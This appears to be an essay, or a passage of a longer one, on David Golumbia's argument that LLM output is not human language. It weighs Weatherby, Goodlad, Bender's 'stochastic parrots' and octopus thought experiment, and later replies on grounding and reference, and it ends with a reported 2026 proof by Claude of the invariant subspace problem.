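In 2009, Golumbia wrote about logicians and technicians who wanted someone to lead them down the "glory road" to "machines speaking". He clearly thought this ambition was foolish, but the passages that Benzon quotes contain no prediction of failure that later progress could refute. Benzon defended the field against him but was also cautious. In 2016, he ranked high-quality translation as harder than chess, said that nobody knew when or if machines would manage it, and wouldn't have used the free translation services for a legal document or a poem.

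Machines now speak, at least in the sense that Golumbia was mocking. In 2026 LLMs hold long conversations, translate on request and write working software. The literary scholar Lauren Goodlad, a critic of the industry, says in the interview *Putting Humanities in the Loop* (University of California Press, 2026) that Anthropic's coding tool has sped up changes in how programmers are likely to work. She also mentions "agentic" AI, which connects an LLM to other programs so that it can act as well as write, though she thinks these systems can rarely replace human workers.

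Golumbia's conclusion now has to rest on where the text comes from, as with the banknote, because the models' output is no longer clumsy enough to support it. Agents make this version of the argument harder to defend too. Suppose an agent writes to a hotel, haggles over the price and books a room. It learned to do this from records, but the hotel now has one fewer room to sell, and it's a stretch to say that only the clerk took part in the exchange.

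### Weatherby: LLMs produce real language

Leif Weatherby, who teaches German at New York University, rejects the conclusion. His book *Language Machines* (2025) argues that LLMs have captured language as a system of signs. In an interview with Robin Manley, he said that their output is "real language" and called the usual objections "remainder humanism", meaning that critics concede that machines can do something and then insist that humans do it "better or more truly". People who argue this way have to claim a smaller remainder for humans whenever the machines improve.

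Weatherby's theory comes from the Swiss linguist Ferdinand de Saussure, who held that a word gets its value from its contrasts with other words. English has both "sheep" and "mutton" where French has only "mouton", so "sheep" and "mouton" differ in value even when they refer to the same animal. On this view, the whole system comes first, and reference to things is one of its effects.

Deontologistics' *Computation and its Connotations*, a mostly friendly review, explains why language models seem to confirm this. In Word2Vec, a forerunner of LLMs, subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the numbers for "queen". The individual numbers mean nothing, but two networks that start from different random numbers and train on the same text tend to end up with the same relations between words. So text contains a good deal of structure, and a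 machine can find it without seeing the things the words refer to.

Weatherby could accept the reconstructed premise that an LLM computes over records, which he treats as a deposit of culture, and even that this isn't taking part. He told Manley that LLMs don't train during their conversations with users, whereas we regard dialogue as central to how people develop and use language. He would reject the fourth premise because he thinks words count as language through their place in the system. Kirschenbaum (2025), in *Matthew Kirschenbaum reviews Language Machines*, says that Weatherby treats communicative intent, what a speaker wants an audience to understand, as only a "second order property" of sounds and symbols.

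Weatherby's main evidence is that neither readers nor software can reliably tell an LLM's writing from a person's. He infers that we have "basically captured language along its most essential axis". But this follows only if the essential part of language is already in the text, and Golumbia would deny that. Golumbia's earlier charge of circular reasoning applies better to this inference than to the people who build LLMs. Kirschenbaum also notes that the book's examples are all in English or German, and that Weatherby seems to have Indo-European languages in mind when he writes about language in general. Golumbia would surely have noticed this too, since he had worked on Cree and Arapesh.

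Is the reconstructed argument a case of remainder humanism? Golumbia held something like its first premise long before ChatGPT, so that premise isn't a retreat. The phrase "in the human sense" is more suspicious. If it only means "produced by a human", the conclusion is true by definition and we learn nothing about LLMs from it. The phrase has to mean something more, such as that someone is answerable for what is said.

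Weatherby does not mention Golumbia when he explains remainder humanism to Manley, naming Bender, Chomsky and the philosopher Hubert Dreyfus as examples. His views are closer to Golumbia's than the label suggests. Both objected to Chomsky's separation of language from culture, and Weatherby also sees LLMs mainly as tools for turning intellectual work into cheaper labour.

### Goodlad: language is something people do

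Goodlad, a professor of English at Rutgers University, would accept all four premises. Goodlad's *Toward a Critical Theory of Active Language* begins with Winston Smith in *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, who is about to start a diary and may face death or 25 years in a labour camp for it. He sits in front of the blank page and forgets what he meant to say. An LLM could print the same entry, but it would have nothing to say beforehand and would risk nothing by printing it.

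The theory behind the example starts from Saussure's distinction between *langue*, the system of a language, and *parole*, people's actual use of it. Goodlad thinks literary critics have paid too much attention to the system. She draws on the psycholinguist Herbert Clark, who holds that using language means acting so that other people recognize what you mean. She also rejects the suggestion in Weatherby's account that an LLM is a copy of Saussure's system. In her view, *langue* is an idealization that makes sense only in contrast to use, while an LLM is a statistical product that human workers have heavily adjusted.

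In the interview with the University of California Press, she puts the objection in terms of signs. A sign combines a signifier (the mark or sound) with a signified (the concept that goes with it), and she says that LLMs train only on signifiers. That is true of the raw text, but it doesn't settle her disagreement with Weatherby, which is about whether a network can recover something like the concepts from the relations between signifiers.

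She also says that this lack of understanding is why generative AI relies so heavily on human data workers. That reliance is weak evidence of a lack of understanding, because adults also correct children's speech, and we don't conclude from this that children have no language.

Goodlad sounds a lot like Golumbia, but she doesn't discuss his view of language. Her essay cites him once, for his definition of cyberlibertarianism, and the interview doesn't mention him. She starts from a person's "desire to say" something, whereas Golumbia's work with endangered languages suggests that language is a practice a whole community keeps going.

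Both views allow that what people do with the output matters. Suppose a tenant asks a chatbot for a letter of complaint, reads it, agrees with it and signs it. The tenant has then complained to the landlord, and the letter is as much a part of human language as one from a solicitor. According to Deontologistics, Weatherby similarly thinks that these systems don't make judgements but offer options for judgement, which people may adopt or not. So the reconstructed argument is strongest for text that nobody has read or endorsed.

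## How does his position relate to Emily Bender's "stochastic parrots"?

Emily Bender, a computational linguist at the University of Washington, argues that no system can learn meaning from text alone. Golumbia's reconstructed argument is that an LLM isn't taking part in a human practice. The two arguments sound alike and support much the same verdict on ChatGPT, but only Bender's depends on what was in the training data.

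### The octopus and the argument from form

Bender and Koller (2020), in *Climbing towards NLU*, define meaning as a relation between expressions and communicative intents (NLU stands for natural language understanding). In symbols,

M ⊆ E × I,

where E is the set of expressions, I is the set of intents, and each pair (e, i) in M matches an expression with something a person can use it to convey. "It's cold in here" might be paired with a wish that someone would shut the window, and also with a complaint about the landlord. To understand an utterance is to get from e to i. Listeners do this with the help of conventional meaning, the part that stays constant whoever is speaking, plus whatever they know about the speaker.

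Bender and Koller define a language model as any system trained only to predict strings. Its data contains expressions but not what they mean. Suppose a tiny language has two words, *a* for rain and *b* for sun. Someone who sees only the list of words can't tell this language from one in which *a* means sun and *b* means rain.

Their octopus story applies this to conversation. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages by telegraph. A hyperintelligent octopus taps the cable. It knows no English, but it is very good at statistics and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers A itself.

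The octopus handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for building a coconut catapult, it replies "Cool idea, great job!", because B used to say that about similarly worded messages. Then a bear chases A, who has a couple of sticks and asks how to make a weapon out of them. The octopus can't help because it doesn't know what bears or sticks are. GPT-2 produced "You're not going to get away with this!" when Bender and Koller gave it nearly the same question.

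According to the story, the octopus hasn't learned meaning, and its ignorance will eventually show. Only the second claim is a prediction about performance.

Bender and Koller also imagine training a model on all the Java code on GitHub, with no sample inputs or outputs, and then asking it to run a program. They agree that this test would be unfair because nothing in the data shows what the programs do, and say that this is their point. Colleagues objected that some of that code consists of unit tests, which specify the output a program should give for a given input. Bender and Koller concede that a learner equipped to interpret those tests would have partial grounding. They make a similar concession about text combined with photographs or with records of whether a conversation succeeded. Their argument is therefore much narrower than the claim that machines can't understand.

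### The parrot

In *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (2021), Bender, Gebru and colleagues described a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" according to probabilities, "without any reference to meaning". "Stochastic" means random in a way that follows probabilities. They argued that readers supply any coherence the text seems to have, by assuming that somebody meant something by it.

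Much of the paper is about harm. The training data for GPT-2 came from pages that Reddit users had linked to, and in a 2016 survey 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Surveys of Wikipedia's contributors found that only 8.8 to 15% were women or girls. The builders of another dataset threw out every page that contained any of about 400 "bad" words, most of them about sex, which probably removed a lot of gay and transgender people's writing along with the pornography. Adding more data doesn't correct this imbalance if the same groups of people write it.

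In the most alarming example from "Stochastic Parrots", Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after software translated his Arabic "good morning" into Hebrew as "attack them". The danger is real, but it doesn't depend on the theory of meaning. A human translator who understood Arabic and made the same mistake could have got him arrested too.

The phrase eventually "outran the paper", as Bender (2026) wrote in *Stochastic Parrots*. Four days after ChatGPT's release, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman tweeted, "i am a stochastic parrot, and so r u". Bender told Weil (2023), in *You Are Not a Parrot*, that people who say such things lower their estimate of humans to match what the model can do. Golumbia had spent much of his career criticizing that way of thinking, and Altman's joke is a fair summary of computationalism.

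### Bender's position in 2026

In an encyclopedia article published in June in *Artificial Intelligence*, Bender (2026) argues that the term "artificial intelligence" has never referred to a coherent set of technologies. Her view of LLMs has hardly changed. She writes that the models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are, at a fundamental level, "only manipulating linguistic form". She says people think otherwise because readers make sense of any text by asking what its author must have been trying to convey, and so they imagine an author even when there isn't one. ELIZA, a very simple chatbot from 1966, already had this effect on its users.

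Elsewhere in the article, Bender describes how workers rate the output of models and developers use the ratings to adjust them. A system trained that way has been trained on more than string prediction, so it isn't a language model as she and Koller defined the term in 2020. She may still be right about such a system, but their octopus thought experiment doesn't show that she is.

### Bender and Golumbia compared

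Golumbia and Bender both think of language as something people do together. Weil quotes Bender calling it "a human-human interaction", a view that goes back to some of the same psychology that Goodlad uses. But Bender's formal definition of meaning centres on what a speaker wants to convey to a listener, while Golumbia sees language as a practice that belongs to a whole community. Startwords' *mapping latent spaces*, a humanities response to the parrots paper, objects that in historical disciplines it is "far from obvious" that all meaning comes down to intentional communication between individuals. A literary scholar like Golumbia might well have agreed, since the meaning of a proverb or a legal phrase often depends little on what any particular person intended.

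Golumbia and Bender differ most over computation. Golumbia attacked the founding assumptions of computational linguistics from outside the field, while Bender has spent her career in it. She once worked on grammars for a software start-up, and she teaches a course in which students build grammars for lesser-known languages. Golumbia distrusted efforts to write a language down as rules, so he might have found her an odd ally. But Bender is also known for insisting that researchers name the language they are working on, even when it is English, and Golumbia, who wrote *Metadiversity*, would surely have approved.

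Bender's 2026 article criticizes the idea that the brain is a computer. She recounts how earlier writers compared the nervous system to hydraulic machinery, a piano and telephone wiring, and concludes that today's comparison is a social fact, not a necessary one. (This history doesn't show that the comparison is wrong, since the latest metaphor could be the right one.) But she also reports, with apparent sympathy, van Rooij and colleagues' case for keeping computationalism as a research tool. They reject only "makeism", the belief that engineers can rebuild the mind and that doing so would explain it. Golumbia allowed computation a partial role in describing language, but he probably wouldn't have wanted to keep the word "computationalism".

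Golumbia and Bender resemble each other more closely in their politics. Bender's article has sections on AI as an ideology and as a way to centralize power, and it traces enthusiasm for artificial general intelligence back to eugenics, a subject close to that of Golumbia's "The Great White Robot God". However, the 2020 argument has no political premises, so someone who admires AI companies could accept every step of it. Golumbia combined his claims about language and power much more often, which makes his case harder to test.

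Bender and her co-authors wanted to limit language models, while Golumbia's title says that one product built on them, ChatGPT, should not exist. *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* recommends collecting only as much data as developers can afford to document, consulting the people a system might hurt, and perhaps watermarking synthetic text. It also looks for ways to keep the benefits of language models in speech recognition, which can provide captions for deaf people.

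Bender has since moved somewhat closer to Golumbia's position. In the subtitle of her talk *ChatGP-why*, Bender (2023) asks when, "if ever", synthetic text is appropriate. In the slides for another talk, *Don't Try to Get Answers from a Stochastic Parrot*, Bender (2024) argues that even a chatbot whose answers were always correct would be a bad replacement for a search engine, because people learn by comparing sources and refining their questions.

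The parrots paper doesn't cite Golumbia. Bender's 2026 article does, but for an essay on surveillance that Golumbia wrote with Chris Gilliard. There is no known exchange between Bender and Golumbia about language, and the similarity of their views doesn't show that either influenced the other. Both could have taken the idea that meaning depends on how people use language from Wittgenstein, whom Bender has invoked in debate.

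### Can text carry meaning after all?

Piantadosi and Hill (2022), in *Meaning without reference in large language models*, reply to the octopus thought experiment with conceptual role theory, according to which a word's meaning lies in its relations to other concepts. Their best example is the postage stamp. We would still recognize stamps if they were made of glass, were larger than a house, or existed only online, because a stamp is roughly whatever you pay for and attach to a letter to get it delivered. A model that has learned how "stamp" connects with "payment", "letter" and "delivery" has therefore learned a good part of what the word means.

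They also argue that many meaningful words, such as "justice", refer to no object. This objection is weaker than they suppose, because Bender and Koller tied meaning to communicative intents and said these could be about abstract or hypothetical things. Their account therefore doesn't require every word to refer to an object.

The stronger part of the reply is that real text reveals more than the bare list of words in the rain-and-sun language, which left the meanings open. In real text, the word for rain will turn up near "umbrella". Piantadosi and Hill point out that mathematicians can sometimes reconstruct the shape of a system with many dimensions from a one-dimensional record of its behaviour. They also note that models trained on text alone recover much of the geometry of colour, such as which colours are close to which.

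A critic can rightly answer that "umbrella" is only another word, and a pattern of relations might in principle fit two different worlds. But Piantadosi and Hill cite experiments in which a few examples linking colour words to real colours were enough for an LLM to line up its structure with that of the colours themselves. If that's right, the model had already got most of what it needed from text.

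Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, take on reference directly. They ask how the lists of numbers inside an LLM could be about anything in the world, except in the eyes of the people who read its output. Their answer has two parts:

- The internal state must carry information about the thing. An LLM's states do so indirectly, through the people who wrote the text. Most of us have never been near enriched uranium either, and we still manage to talk about it.
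- The state must have the function of carrying that information, in roughly the sense that a heart has the function of pumping blood. Hearts exist today because earlier hearts pumped blood.

Training can provide the function. Suppose judges compare pairs of answers and prefer the truer one, and developers then adjust the model to make such answers more likely. The adjustments will favour internal states that track the facts, because those states help produce true answers.

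Coelho Mollo and Millière also argue, more cautiously, that prediction alone can sometimes do this. A small network called Othello-GPT learned only from lists of moves in the board game Othello, but researchers found that it represented the state of the board. When they changed its internal record of a square from "yours" to "mine", its predicted moves changed to fit the altered board. Othello has a few exact rules, though, and Coelho Mollo and Millière accept that ordinary conversation is much messier.

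Their account also bears on Golumbia because it makes reference depend on origin. They say a network that had the same internal numbers as a trained LLM by luck would refer to nothing. Such a network is like the counterfeit banknote, but they think an LLM has the right kind of history. They call an LLM an additional link in the chain by which people pass on information, which is close to denying the reconstructed premise that it takes no part in the practice.

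But they don't claim that LLMs understand anything. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) asks what grounding is worth if it isn't evidence of understanding. Grounding still matters because it undercuts the claim that the words connect to the world only in readers' minds. The dispute continues, and *Beyond Hooking Onto the World* (2026) asks how reference relates to the internal organization that a model gets from human language.

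### The argument from intentions

Someone could accept all of this and still say that an LLM means nothing, because it intends nothing. Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue in this way that LLM outputs lack literal meaning. Bender and Koller take a milder position, or at least did in 2020. In their thought experiment, when the octopus sends "Cool idea, great job!", A works out the conventional English meaning of those words. So the sentence has its usual English meaning, but the octopus didn't mean anything by it.

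Piantadosi and Hill reply that "intending" can mean two things. If it means putting an internal representation into words, LLMs do it all the time. If it means planning what to achieve by speaking, they think large models probably do it in a crude and implicit way. That second claim was a guess in 2022 and is easier to believe of an AI agent that books hotels, although a defender of the argument can say that a plan isn't an intention unless the planner wants something.

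*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* offers a better test in a footnote. To distinguish a system that developers merely steer towards a topic from one with communicative intent, it suggests asking whether the system, or the organization that runs it, is accountable for the truth of its output. The answer depends on institutions, which people can change. If a court holds an airline to what its chatbot promised a passenger, the airline is accountable for the promise, whatever is going on inside the machine. This version of Bender's argument is also the closest to Golumbia's, since being answerable to other people is a large part of belonging to a practice.

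### What the results of 2026 refute

Bender and Koller predicted that a system trained only on form would fail "a sufficiently sensitive test". They thought it would have to memorize endless pairs of messages and replies, because people always have new things to say. Coelho Mollo and Millière observe that LLMs already give plausible answers to questions like the one about the coconut catapult.

Mathematics is a far harder test. *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (Matemáticas y sus fronteras, December 2026) describes a five-page paper, signed by Anthropic's model Claude and posted by the company on 2 December, that settles a problem open for decades. Rotating ordinary space about an axis moves nearly everything but maps the axis onto itself. The invariant subspace problem asks whether every bounded linear operator (a well-behaved transformation) on a separable,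 infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space must likewise map some closed subspace, other than the zero subspace and the whole space, into itself. Claude proved that the answer is no by constructing an operator with no such subspace. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version of it passed computer proof checkers.

The system could not have memorized the answer to a question that had been open for decades. The result refutes the forecast that systems built on next-word prediction will fail on new problems, and it makes "haphazardly" a poor description of what they do. It also counts against the claim in Bender's 2024 slides that when a chatbot's output is correct, "this is just by chance". She may have meant that the system doesn't aim at truth, but developers now train models on tasks with checkable answers, and that training favours correct answers.

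Bender's defenders have two reasonable replies. The first is that mathematics may be the area where a system can do the most with form alone, since a proof checker also works by comparing symbols with rules and has no acquaintance with Hilbert spaces, and that helping someone fend off a bear is different. The second is that Claude, unlike the octopus, was trained to do more than predict text, so its success can't refute a claim about systems trained only to do that. The second reply is correct, but it means that Bender's argument doesn't apply to the products people use.

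The same goes for models that learn from pictures or by acting. A model that writes a program, runs it and learns from the result has access to what Bender and Koller said was missing from the Java code, so by their own account it could learn some of the meaning. Pictures are less certain to help. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that matching images with captions doesn't by itself give a model's states the function of tracking the world, and that a model can acquire this function without any images.

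These results don't show that Claude meant anything by its proof. They also don't make anyone accountable when a chatbot gives a tenant bad legal advice, or address the biases in the training data. They don't weaken Golumbia's reconstructed argument, but it wouldn't have been evidence for him if Claude had made no progress on the problem.
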